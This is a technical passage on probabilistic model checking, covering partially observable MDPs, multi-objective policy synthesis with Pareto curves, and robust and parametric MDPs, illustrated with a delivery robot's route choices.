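### When the policy cannot see the state

The policies above can depend on the exact current state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations and a function that assigns one observation to each state. A policy may then depend only on the observations and actions so far, so it cannot distinguish two states reached with the same history of observations and actions.

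Suppose the short corridor in the delivery robot's building is clear on half of all days and crowded on the rest, and the robot cannot tell which. On clear days, a short attempt delivers with probability 0.98 and turns back or crashes with probability 0.01 each. On crowded days, the probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19. These average to the values in the original table. A robot that could see the corridor would take the short route on clear days and the long one on crowded days, and would deliver with probability 0.976. A robot that cannot see it does best by always taking the long route, which delivers with probability 0.962. An ordinary MDP analysis would give 0.976, which this robot cannot achieve.

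The history tells the policy something about the hidden state. A belief is a probability distribution over the states, given the history. If the belief is b, then after action a and observation z the new belief in each state t with observation z is

b′(t) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, t) / N,

where N is the probability of observing z. States with other observations get probability 0. If the robot tries the short route and has to turn back, its belief that the corridor is crowded rises from 0.5 to 0.95. A second return raises it to 0.997, and further returns bring it ever closer to 1.

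Treating beliefs as states turns a POMDP into an ordinary MDP, but usually one with infinitely many states. Whether some policy exceeds a given probability is undecidable, which Volk and colleagues credit to Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003). It is undecidable because a belief's exact probabilities can store unlimited information. A POMDP can encode a counter's value n as a probability such as 2⁻ⁿ, which lets it simulate a computer with unlimited memory. The policy's actions represent the steps of a computation, and hidden random checks penalise any incorrect step. An algorithm that decided whether a policy can exceed the threshold would therefore also decide whether the computer ever halts, which is impossible in general.

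Limiting the policy's memory makes the problem decidable. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) considers deterministic policies with n memory settings, for which synthesis is NP-complete. The method makes one copy of each state and observation per memory setting, then searches for a memoryless policy on the larger POMDP.

Tools can also bound the optimal value without restricting the policy's memory. Storm explores part of the belief MDP and bounds the value of the beliefs where it stops. Any concrete policy gives a lower bound on the maximum, and assuming the state is fully observable from that point on gives an upper bound. In a version of Orchard where someone secretly steals fruit before the game starts, the two bounds on the maximum probability of winning agree to five decimal places at 0.6599. A player who could see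 the trees would win with probability 0.6657.

### Learning a policy from a planner's advice

Planners based on sampling handle larger POMDPs by simulating possible futures before each move, but they give no guarantee in advance. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, use such a planner as an adviser and leave the guarantee to a model checker. Their method, CPLUS, looks for a policy whose probability of staying safe forever exceeds a threshold. It adapts L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning a finite automaton by asking questions:

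1. Ask the planner which action it would take after various short histories.
2. Merge histories that lead to the same recorded advice into one memory setting. This produces a finite-state controller, meaning a policy with finitely many memory settings.
3. Let Storm compute the controller's probability of staying safe. Return the controller if the probability exceeds the threshold.
4. Otherwise, search the unsafe runs that Storm returns for a point where the controller departs from the planner's advice. Add the missing distinction and repeat. If there is no such point, give up.

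Storm's step is easy because the POMDP and the controller together form a finite Markov chain. In one example, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its square, and each move leaves it in place with probability 0.1. The first controller always moves the robot right, which takes it off the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The second counts three moves to the right, then moves the robot up and down between safe squares. It is safe with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which is above the threshold of 0.7, so CPLUS returns it.

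Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if any policy exceeds a safety threshold, one with finite memory does too, so it is enough to search finite-state controllers. A run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which some policy can guarantee safety. For some number of steps d, the probability of reaching such a belief within d steps therefore exceeds the threshold. The new policy only has to remember the first d steps and then switch to the policy that guarantees safety, which also needs only finite memory. A program could in principle find such a controller by trying them all in turn, but if none exists it would search forever.

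CPLUS is certain to finish if the planner's advice amounts to a finite-state policy that exceeds the threshold by some margin. The advice may not meet this condition, partly because the planner discounts the future by 0.95 per step, so a crash 50 steps ahead counts for less than 8% of an immediate one. Bad advice can prevent CPLUS from finding a policy, but it cannot make CPLUS return an unsafe one, since Storm checks the undiscounted probability.

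In the experiments, which had a ten-minute limit, CPLUS did well when the policy needed a lot of memory. For a hallway where the robot has to move right 50 times and then down, CPLUS found a controller with 53 memory settings in 139 seconds, while PAYNT found none. But on random grids with holes, PAYNT solved every instance that CPLUS did, in hundredths of a second, because a single memory setting was enough. With a threshold of 0.5, CPLUS solved all five of the smallest grids but none of the five largest. Storm's belief exploration failed on all the grids, even after millions of beliefs, because it could not guarantee safety beyond the point where it stopped.

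On the hallways, card games and other navigation tasks, Storm's own policies met every threshold, often faster than CPLUS. So in these experiments CPLUS never succeeded where both Storm and PAYNT failed, but it sometimes produced a smaller policy. In one card game that PAYNT could not solve, CPLUS used Storm's policy, which covered 2,526 beliefs, as a guide and learned a controller with 108 memory settings. CPLUS performs poorly when there are many different observations, and Chakraborty and colleagues recommend running it alongside the other tools.

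## Trading several objectives against each other

The synthesis methods above optimise a single number, but the delivery robot's designers care about at least two. "Always short" needs the fewest attempts but crashes with probability 0.111, while "always long" reduces the crash probability to 0.038 but needs the most attempts. Suppose the building's managers want the robot to be as quick as possible with a crash probability of at most 0.05. Optimising either number alone does not solve this problem.

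### Achievable points and the Pareto curve

With several objectives, a policy's result is a point with one coordinate per objective. A point is achievable if some policy does at least as well in every coordinate. One point dominates another if it is at least as good in every coordinate and better in at least one. The Pareto curve consists of the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates.

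*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with two targets and a single choice among three actions. The actions reach the two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). A random choice between actions gives a weighted average of their points, so the Pareto curve consists of two line segments, one from (0, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.5) and the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0). Raising the first target's probability by 0.1 lowers the second target's by 0.06 along the first segment and by 0.5 along the other, so a designer who sees the whole curve would probably choose (0.5, 0.5).

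Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, distinguish three kinds of query:

- An **achievability query** asks whether one policy can meet several bounds together, for example at most 1.8 attempts on average and a crash probability of at most 0.05.
- A **numerical query** asks for the best value of one objective under bounds on the others, such as the fewest attempts with a crash probability of at most 0.05.
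- A **Pareto query** asks for the whole curve.

In PRISM, the numerical query for the robot is `multi(R{"attempts"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.05 [ F "crashed" ])`. PRISM's manual page *Multi-objective Properties* explains that C stands for the expected total reward over the whole run, whereas the usual F operator stops counting at a target.

### A linear program over expected visits

Etessami and colleagues answer such queries with a linear program. Its variable y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the run takes action a in state s. For every state s that is not a target,

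Σₐ y(s, a) = start(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′),

where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for all others. The left side counts departures from s and the right side counts arrivals.

Every objective is a linear expression in these variables. An expected total reward is the sum of r(s, a) · y(s, a). The probability of reaching an absorbing target equals the expected number of times a run enters it, because a run can enter it at most once. This expected number is the sum of P(s, a, target) · y(s, a). Each bound on an objective therefore adds one linear constraint.

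Let u and v again be the expected numbers of short and long attempts. The robot's program is

minimise u + v

subject to u + v = 1 + 0.1u + 0.48v, 0.1u + 0.02v ≤ 0.05 and u, v ≥ 0.

At the optimum the crash limit holds with equality, so u = 0.5 − 0.2v. Substituting this into the first constraint, which simplifies to 0.9u + 0.52v = 1, gives v ≈ 1.618 and u ≈ 0.176. The robot makes 1.794 attempts on average. As before, the probability of choosing an action in a state is its share of the visits to that state, so the robot takes the short route with probability 0.176/1.794 ≈ 0.098 on each attempt.

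The expected number of visits to a state can be infinite, for example if a policy waits at a locked door forever. Etessami and colleagues therefore first remove the states that cannot reach any target. They then prove that if any policy meets the bounds, even one that uses memory, the linear program has a solution, and that solution gives a memoryless policy that also meets them. This result holds for absorbing targets, and temporal logic goals reduce to this case by taking the product of the model with an automaton.

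### Memory, randomisation or both

| Policy | Expected attempts | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| always short | 1.111 | 0.111 |
| two long attempts, then short ones | 1.736 | 0.055 |
| short with probability 0.098 each time | 1.794 | 0.050 |
| three long attempts, then short ones | 1.833 | 0.046 |
| always long | 1.923 | 0.038 |

All five points lie on a straight line, which is the robot's Pareto curve. Along it, each additional 0.01 of crash probability saves about 0.11 attempts.

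Of the two memoryless deterministic policies, only "always long" meets the limit. With memory, the robot can switch to the short route after three long attempts, which lowers the average from 1.923 to 1.833. A deterministic policy cannot improve on this with more memory. Taking the short route on any of the first three attempts raises the crash probability to at least 0.0535, which is above the limit, and switching to it right after the third attempt is the quickest of the remaining options. A policy therefore has to make a random choice to reach 1.794.

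Randomising never helped with a single objective. Here, the quicker policy exceeds the risk limit and the safer one carries less risk than the limit allows, so a random mixture of the two can be quicker than the safer policy and still stay within the limit.

The robot can also make its random choice just once, at the start of the run. If it commits to "always short" with probability 0.159 and to "always long" otherwise, it gets the same two averages. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove that for d objectives whose expected values are finite under every policy, a single random choice among at most d + 1 deterministic policies can match the averages of any policy. Their example is a commuter who wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 0.9 and to travel for less than 27 on average, during a rail strike. No deterministic plan achieves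 both goals, but a mixture of "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

Some goals need memory as well as randomisation. Suppose a robot in one room can stay there or move permanently to a second room, and we want each room to have a positive probability of being visited infinitely often. Under a deterministic policy, the robot ends up in the same room on every run. Under a memoryless policy that leaves with a fixed positive probability at each step, it almost surely leaves the first room eventually. The robot has to toss a coin once and remember the result. Etessami and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that even such weak requirements can need both memory and randomisation. Memory is also necessary when a run can pass through one target on the way to another, as in the patrol task.

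### Is a random choice acceptable where safety is at stake?

*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) lists practical objections to randomised policies. Random choices make runs hard to reproduce, which complicates debugging. People often dislike them in medicine, and they are unsuitable for product design, where every unit should have the same design.

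Recording the random numbers largely answers the first objection, but the last one is more serious. If the manufacturer made the one-off choice for each robot instead of for each parcel, about one robot in six would always take the short route. The average crash probability over the fleet would still be 0.05 per parcel, but people working near those robots would face a probability of 0.111, more than twice the limit.

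A fresh random choice before every attempt avoids this. Whenever the robot is back at the start, its probability of crashing from then on is 0.05. Under the deterministic plan, that probability rises to 0.111 after three returns. So a deterministic policy isn't necessarily more cautious than a randomized one, and the requirement has to specify when the limit applies. If the limit must hold even after the robot has picked its route, only "always long" is acceptable, because a single short attempt crashes with probability 0.1.

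If an average over all parcels is enough, the deterministic plan takes only about 2% more attempts than the randomised optimum. The extra attempts seem worth accepting for behaviour that engineers can predict and test.

### Exploring the curve with weighted sums

Linear programs become a bottleneck on large models, as they do for a single objective. Forejt and colleagues avoid them by combining the objectives into a weighted sum, which ordinary value iteration can optimise. For two objectives the method works roughly as follows:

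1. Optimise each objective alone. This gives the two ends of the curve.
2. Take two neighbouring points and choose weights that give both the same score.
3. Optimise the weighted sum with those weights. If the result has a better score, it is a new point on the curve. Otherwise the line between the two neighbours belongs to the curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

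For the robot, step 1 finds the policies "always short" and "always long". They have the same score if a crash counts as much as 11.18 attempts. With these weights, the lowest possible score is 2.353, and both policies attain it, so the line segment between them is the whole curve. The same run also rules out an average of 1.7 attempts with a crash probability of 0.05, because that would score 1.7 + 11.18 × 0.05 ≈ 2.259, which is below the minimum.

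Each run thus improves an inner and an outer bound on the curve. The inner bound holds because every mixture of the policies found so far is achievable, and the outer bound holds because no policy can beat the best weighted score. In their experiments, Forejt and colleagues stopped when the two bounds were within 10⁻⁴ of each other. The final policy makes a single random choice among the deterministic policies that the runs produced.

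That last step is essential because a designer who only adds a crash penalty to the objective and tunes it by hand will never hit 0.05 reliably. The optimal policy is "always short" when the penalty is below 11.18 attempts and "always long" when it is above. At exactly 11.18, every policy has the same score, so optimizing the score won't reliably select the one the designer wants.

The weighted-sum method was much faster than linear programming. On a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, it took 0.87 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for the linear program. With 181,129 states, it took 2.8 seconds, while the linear program ran out of memory. The largest model the weighted-sum method solved, a task scheduler with 2.5 million states, took over an hour. Value iteration also handles deadlines, for which linear programming is impractical.

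The method is fast partly because it usually needs few runs. None of the two-objective curves in these experiments took more than 11, but this is not guaranteed in general. Etessami and colleagues construct models with n states and two reachability objectives whose curves have on the order of n^(log n) corners, which grows faster than any polynomial in n. They also show that an approximate curve, which may miss each achievable point by a factor of up to 1 + ε, can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε.

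The inner and outer bounds are only as reliable as the value iteration that computes them, and Forejt and colleagues used the traditional stopping rule. In the thesis *The State of Multi-Objective Model Checking*, van Wijk found several mistakes in leading tools, traced their origins and corrected most of them. Van Wijk found further mistakes by replicating the most common papers on the subject. *Tools and Algorithms for Sound Multi-Objective Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hartmanns, Quatmann and van Wijk, 2026) presents a sound implementation in mcsta.

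### More objectives

The time needed to compute the Pareto curve grows quickly with the number of objectives. On a model of team formation with 908,000 states, Forejt and colleagues needed 6 runs and 13 seconds for two objectives, but 57 runs and 142 seconds for three. For a fixed number of objectives, deciding whether a point is achievable takes polynomial time. If the number can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard even for reachability objectives alone. One reason is that a strategy may need to record which targets have been visited, and the memory for this can grow exponentially with the number of targets.

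### Sampling policies instead of searching for them

*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that draws policies at random and estimates their values by simulation. Its memory use does not grow with the number of states, but it does not provide an outer bound.

A table with one action per state would take too much memory, so each policy is stored as a 32-bit number. When a simulated run reaches a state with k actions, the program hashes the policy number together with the state, divides the result by k, and uses the remainder to pick the action. The same policy number always gives the same action in the same state. A few extra bits record which targets the run has reached.

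The simulations give a confidence interval for each objective, and together the intervals form a box around the policy's estimated point. The program takes the most pessimistic corner of every box, and all mixtures of these corners form an inner approximation of the curve. With thousands of boxes, some would miss the policy's true point by chance, so the method divides the permitted error probability among them. In the experiments, the whole inner approximation was correct with a confidence of at least 90%.

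A finite sample of policies cannot give an outer bound, because it may miss the best policies. Suppose a good policy needs one particular action out of two in each of 30 states. A random policy has a chance of about one in a billion of choosing correctly in all of them, and the experiments sampled fewer than 10,000 policies each. D'Argenio and colleagues prove that the method, if run forever, almost surely converges to the true curve, provided that the sampling eventually produces every policy. However, a user who stops it cannot tell how close the result is to that curve. Sampling can therefore show, with the stated confidence, that a set of bounds is achievable, but not that it is unachievable, which verification against an attacker would require.

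The tests used 40 instances of 15 models. D'Argenio and colleagues measured quality by how much the approximation had to be scaled up to cover the true curve, so a factor of 1 is perfect. The ranges reflect different settings of the method.

| Model | Objectives | States | Exhaustive model checking | Sampling | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree | 6 | 317 | over 1 hour | 10 s to 8.4 min | 1.00–1.42 |
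| Deep-sea treasure | 2 | 532,000 | 3.8 min | 2.4–22 s | 1.35–1.71 |
| Energy-aware scheduling | 2 | 409,000 | 7.6 s | 5.7–13 s | 6.84–20.3 |
| Breakable bottles | 3 | 40.6 million | over 1 hour | 9.8–28 s | 43.5–117 |

Sampling also returned a curve within seconds for a fruit tree model with about 2.7 billion states, though nobody knows how good that curve is. Most policies in the fruit tree models are close to optimal, which suits random sampling. On many navigation models the approximation factor was infinite, which can happen when the best value of a cost is 0 and the approximation finds only positive values. Two instances timed out after ten minutes, including one with 3,460 states that exhaustive model checking solved in 0.1 seconds.

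Simulating many policies a few times each usually worked better than simulating a few policies many times. The most successful variant discarded policies that looked dominated and replaced them with new ones. Even so, changing only the random seed could alter the result considerably.

### Insisting on simple policies

Finding a suitable policy is harder when it can use neither randomisation nor memory. Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a memoryless deterministic policy can achieve a given point is NP-complete, even with two objectives. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

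Meeting several objectives together can require a randomized policy. For example, a run might enter one of three rooms with probabilities 3/14, 5/14 and 6/14, and in each room the policy sends it to goal A or goal B. A policy that tosses a fair coin in every room reaches each goal with probability 1/2. A deterministic policy could do this only by splitting the numbers 3, 5 and 6 into two groups that each add up to 7, which is impossible. For a long list of numbers, every known method for deciding whether an equal split exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

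Weighted sums don't solve this problem, because the points of deterministic policies need not form a convex curve. For example, suppose the delivery robot has a third route that delivers with probability 0.513, turns back with 0.46 and crashes with 0.027. A robot that always takes this route needs 1.852 attempts on average and eventually crashes with probability 0.05. This is the quickest memoryless deterministic policy within the limit. But a mixture of "always short" and "always long" has the same crash probability and needs only 1.794 attempts on average. For every choice of weights, some other policy therefore has a better weighted sum than the third route, so optimizing weighted sums never finds it.

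Delgrange and colleagues instead use a mixed-integer linear program, in which a variable for each state and action must be 0 or 1. Adding the memory setting to the state extends the method to policies with a fixed amount of memory. Using Storm and the solver Gurobi, they approximated the curves of 13 benchmarks, some with tens of thousands of states. Many of these models had more than 10^10,000 memoryless deterministic policies, too many to try one by one.

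## Models whose probabilities are uncertain: intervals and parameters

All the calculations so far treated the numbers in the delivery robot's table as exact. But a crash probability of 0.02 might come from a few hundred logged trips, and the true value could be 0.01 or 0.04. A model checker can include this uncertainty in the model and compute an answer that holds for every possible value.

Two common models represent different kinds of uncertainty about transition probabilities. In an interval MDP, each transition probability can vary within its own range. In a parametric Markov chain, the probabilities are expressions in unknown constants, called parameters. A parameter can appear in many transitions and has the same value in all of them.

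Suppose the robot takes a lift whose doors open on the left with probability p and on the right with probability 1 − p, independently at each stop. The value of p is unknown but lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot loses its parcel if the doors open left at the first stop and right at the second, which happens with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 0.25. An interval model lets the probability of opening left differ between stops, so it also allows doors that open left with probability 0.9 at the first stop and right with probability 0.9 at the second. The maximum probability of losing the parcel in the interval model is therefore 0.81.

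The interval answer is safe, because the interval model includes every chain in the parametric model. But if the limit is 0.3, the interval model leads to rejecting a design that meets the limit for every value of p. Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, raise the same objection using the example of a coin. In an interval model, the probability of heads may depend on the memory state of whoever tosses it, which is unrealistic.

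### The worst case over intervals

Suppose the designers know only ranges for the probabilities of the long route's outcomes: 0.4 to 0.6 for delivering, 0.38 to 0.58 for turning back and 0.01 to 0.04 for crashing. Any three values within these ranges are possible if they add up to 1. A later section explains how to get such ranges from data.

Robust value iteration computes the delivery probability that the robot can guarantee. It adds a minimum to the Bellman equation:

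x(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₜ P(t) · x(t)

Here P runs over all the distributions that the ranges allow for action a in state s. For expected rewards, r(s, a) joins the right-hand side as before. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey of the field, describe a greedy rule that finds the minimum without a general-purpose solver:

1. Give every next state its lower bound. What is missing from a total of 1 is the budget.
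2. Go through the next states from the lowest current value to the highest, and raise each one to its upper bound until the budget runs out.

Moving probability from a better state to a worse one lowers the average, and after step 2 no such move is possible. For the long route, the lower bounds add up to 0.79, so the budget is 0.21:

| Next state | Value | Range | Added | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
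| Crashed | 0 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Back at the start | x | 0.38–0.58 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Delivered | 1 | 0.4–0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the robot always takes the long route, its worst-case delivery probability satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.56x, so x = 0.4/0.44 ≈ 0.909, which is still higher than the short route's 0.889. Going through the states in the opposite order gives the best case, with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01 and a delivery probability of 0.6/0.61 ≈ 0.984.

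If the upper bound for a crash is raised to 0.06, the long route's worst-case delivery probability falls to 0.4/0.46 ≈ 0.870, and the robust choice becomes the short route. The switch happens at a bound of 0.05, where both routes guarantee 0.4/0.45 ≈ 0.889. If the original estimates were right, however, choosing the short route gives the robot a delivery probability of 0.889 when the long route would have given it 0.962.

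Policy iteration adapts to intervals in the same way as value iteration, but linear programming does not adapt in the worst case. An action's value is then the minimum of several linear expressions, and requiring x(s) to be at least that minimum is not a convex constraint. In the best case, the minimum becomes a maximum, which splits into ordinary linear constraints.

Ranges that include 0 need extra care. Suppose a door opens with a probability between 0 and 0.5 at each attempt. The robot eventually gets through if this probability is positive and never does if it is 0, so its worst-case probability of getting through is 0. But the equation has many solutions, as it did for the locked door, and an upper bound that starts at 1 stays at 1. Many treatments avoid the problem by requiring positive lower bounds. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) instead merges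 the end components of the interval chain, as for ordinary MDPs, and adds a transition for the possibility of staying inside forever.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines the greedy rule with interval iteration, which keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each state's worst-case value. The algorithm multiplies the upper estimates by a factor below 1 at every update to make them fall. This factor acts like a discount factor and could push an upper estimate below the true value on a model whose runs stay undecided for a long time.

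### Who chooses the route, and who chooses the probabilities

The robust reading assumes that the robot picks the route and the probabilities turn out as badly as possible. Suilen and colleagues also describe a cooperative reading, in which the probabilities turn out as well as possible. If the building's doors determine the route, the policy is adversarial too. With a crash bound of 0.06, this gives four different answers:

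| Route chosen by | Probabilities | Delivery probability | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot | worst case | 0.889 | short |
| robot | best case | 0.984 | long |
| doors, adversarially | worst case | 0.870 | long |
| doors, adversarially | best case | 0.889 | short |

A safety requirement on a finished controller should be checked against the worst case over the probabilities. The cooperative value can show that a requirement is impossible to meet. For example, no policy can meet a requirement of 0.99 here under any of the allowed probabilities, so the designers would have to improve the robot or change the building.

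An unknown probability, such as the long route's crash probability, may stay fixed throughout a run or change from one attempt to the next. The robot's guaranteed value is 0.909 in both cases. Once the robot has a memoryless policy, the adversary faces an MDP whose actions are the allowed distributions. A memoryless choice is optimal in that MDP, so changing the probabilities during a run gives the adversary no advantage. With a deadline, changing them can help the adversary, because the worst distribution may depend on how many steps remain.

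In the lift example, the difference is large even without a deadline. The maximum is 0.25 if p is fixed and 0.81 if p can change between stops.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation minimises over transition probabilities separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the probabilities chosen for one state-action pair don't restrict the choice for any other, a condition called (s, a)-rectangularity. Interval MDPs always satisfy it. A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, allows dependencies between the probabilities for different actions in the same state, but not between those for different states.

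Suppose a cleaning cart blocks the left of two corridors with probability c and otherwise blocks the right one, where c lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The robot has a single attempt and can't see the cart. If it always goes left, it gets through with probability only 0.1 in the worst case. If it tosses a fair coin to choose a corridor, it gets through with probability 0.5 whatever c is. If the model instead gave each corridor's blocking probability its own range from 0.1 to 0.9, both probabilities could be 0.9, and tossing the coin would guarantee only 0.1.

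So under s-rectangularity the best policy may have to randomise. Randomising helps only if the adversary fixes c before seeing the result of the coin flip. Suilen and colleagues give a similar example in which the guaranteed reward is 75 if the adversary can't see the latest action and 55 if it can.

The lift model is not rectangular at all, since p links two different states. For discounted rewards and fixed unknown probabilities, the survey lists the following results for convex uncertainty sets, which it credits to Wiesemann and colleagues:

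| Uncertainty set | Policies that suffice | Evaluating one policy |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | memoryless, deterministic | polynomial time |
| s-rectangular | memoryless, randomised | polynomial time |
| non-rectangular | history-dependent, randomised | NP-hard |

In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) study which uncertainty sets allow a solution by dynamic programming. Both forms of rectangularity are sufficient.

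Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies exact solutions when linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set. In the (s, a)-rectangular case, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time, and deciding whether some policy guarantees a given value is in NP. In the s-rectangular case, this decision problem is in PSPACE, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also solve parity games, which are infinite two-player games whose complexity was a long-standing open question when the paper appeared. For ordinary MDPs, linear programming solves the same decision problem in polynomial time.

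With a fixed discount factor, robust policy iteration takes polynomial time in the (s, a)-rectangular case. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) strengthens this to strongly polynomial time for uncertainty sets that limit the largest error in any single probability.

### Other uncertainty sets

Intervals let every probability be wrong by its full margin at once, as far as the requirement that they sum to 1 allows. An L₁ set instead limits the total error. It contains all distributions whose absolute differences from a central estimate add up to at most d. The worst case moves probability d/2 from the best next states to the worst one. If the estimates for the long route are 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02 and d is 0.06, the crash probability rises to 0.05 and the delivery probability per attempt falls to 0.47. Always taking the long route then guarantees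 a delivery probability of 0.47/0.52 ≈ 0.904.

Other sets use statistical measures of the distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their inner problems are harder, particularly in s-rectangular models. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) presents specialised algorithms for four such measures. In its experiments, robust value iteration with these algorithms still worked at sizes where general-purpose solvers became too slow or had numerical problems.

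A multi-environment MDP is a finite list of complete MDPs, one of which applies for the whole run. The corridor that is clear on some days and crowded on others is an example if nobody knows how often each happens. Memory helps because the policy can learn from the run which environment it is in.

Some non-rectangular sets remain manageable. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) cover one named after the saying that lightning does not strike twice. It allows the probabilities to deviate from their estimates in only a limited number of states, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong together.

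### One unknown crash probability

Now suppose the designers trust the long route's delivery probability of 0.5 but not its crash probability x. The robot turns back with probability 0.5 − x. If it always takes the long route, its delivery probability v satisfies

v = 0.5 + (0.5 − x)v, and therefore v = 0.5/(0.5 + x).

From this formula we can work out which values of x would change a conclusion, which we couldn't do from a single probability. The long route is better than the short one when 0.5/(0.5 + x) exceeds 8/9, which means x < 0.0625. The true value of x could therefore be three times the estimate of 0.02 without changing the decision. A requirement of 0.95 leaves a much smaller margin for error, since it holds only up to x ≈ 0.026.

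If x can be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.1, the better route depends on x. A robust policy cannot depend on x, so it takes the short route, because the long one guarantees only 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833. Researchers who study parametric MDPs usually ask instead whether some parameter value makes the requirement true under every policy. This question suits parameters that designers control, such as how often a protocol retries.

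### Eliminating states

For larger chains, a program can derive the formula by removing one state after another. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, describe two operations:

- **Remove a self-loop.** If a state returns to itself with probability q, delete the loop and divide its other probabilities by 1 − q.
- **Bypass a state.** For every way into the state and every way out of it, multiply the two probabilities and add the product to the direct transition.

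The calculation for the robot on the long route uses only the first operation, which turns 0.5 into 0.5/(1 − (0.5 − x)), the formula above. To see both operations, suppose the robot gets from the depot to a hallway with probability x and otherwise breaks down. From the hallway it returns to the depot with probability y and otherwise delivers. Bypassing the hallway gives the depot a self-loop with probability xy and a direct transition to delivery with probability x(1 − y). Removing the loop then gives the probability of delivery, x(1 − y)/(1 − xy).

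The result is always a fraction of two polynomials, but it can be very large. A run that must pass n checkpoints, with a separate unknown failure probability xᵢ at each, succeeds with probability (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₙ). Multiplied out, this has 2ⁿ terms, which is over a billion for 30 checkpoints. A program could keep this product in factored form, but Jansen and colleagues explain that, in general, the size unavoidably grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, it grows only polynomially with the number of states. The size also depends heavily on the order of elimination, which tools choose by rules of thumb.

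Medium-sized formulas are still feasible to compute. For a circuit model with about 300,000 states, a program computed a formula with 4,640 terms in about 90 seconds. For a Bayesian network model with 200 parameters, computing a formula with 7.5 million terms took about 400 seconds. After computing a formula, one still has to find the parameter values for which it exceeds the limit.

### Checking a whole region

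A region is a set of parameter values, usually with one range per parameter. Region verification checks whether a requirement holds at every point in the region. Testing sample points can find a violation but can't rule one out, since the region has infinitely many points.

Parameter lifting, introduced in *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), avoids the formula. It treats every occurrence of a parameter as independent, the same pessimistic step as in the lift example. If the probabilities depend on each parameter in a simple enough way, the extremes lie at the ends of the parameter ranges. The chain then becomes an ordinary MDP, with one action for the low end and one for the high end, and any model checker can compute its maximum. If the result is too pessimistic, the program splits the region and checks each part.

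For the lift with a limit of 0.3, the checks give these upper bounds on the probability of losing the parcel:

| Range of p | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.9 | 0.81 | split |
| 0.1–0.5 | 0.45 | split |
| 0.1–0.3 | 0.27 | verified |
| 0.3–0.5 | 0.35 | split |
| 0.3–0.4 | 0.28 | verified |
| 0.4–0.5 | 0.30 | verified |

The ranges above 0.5 are a mirror image, so the proof takes 11 checks in total. Each split makes the bounds less pessimistic, because two copies of p can't differ by much if both lie in a narrow range. The method could not prove a limit of exactly 0.25, because every range that contains 0.5 has a bound slightly above 0.25.

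The 2016 paper reports models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. The number of parameters limits the method more, because halving the ranges of k parameters creates 2ᵏ regions. Jansen and colleagues put the practical limit at about 15 parameters, unless the dependencies have little effect. Lifting can also stall on small models. On a self-stabilising protocol with one parameter and 33 states, it settled 64% of the parameter range within milliseconds, but only another 2% in the rest of an hour. A constraint solver working on the equations settled 99% in 15 seconds. On a circuit with two parameters, lifting did better than the solver.

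Heck and colleagues reduce the pessimism before any splitting with a "big-step" transformation, which merges consecutive steps that use the same parameter. In the lift example, it replaces the two stops with a single step of probability p(1 − p), whose exact range is 0.09 to 0.25, so one check proves that the limit of 0.3 holds. Standard lifting can't handle such a step because p(1 − p) first rises and then falls. Their generalised method handles it by replacing the parametric chain with an interval chain instead of an MDP.

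The transformation can save a lot of time. On the nrp benchmark with 100 parameters, the new method needed one region and two seconds. Without the transformation, it exceeded the one-hour limit with only five parameters. On one circuit benchmark, though, the transformation sometimes took more time than it saved. Without the transformation, the generalised method was on average 1.46 times slower than standard lifting on models that both could handle.

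Interval chains also help when one state has many uncertain successors. Standard lifting builds an MDP with an action for every combination of high and low values. On a test model with 23 successors, it took 126 seconds, and with 24 it ran out of its 32 GB of memory. The generalised method took less than a second with 32 successors.

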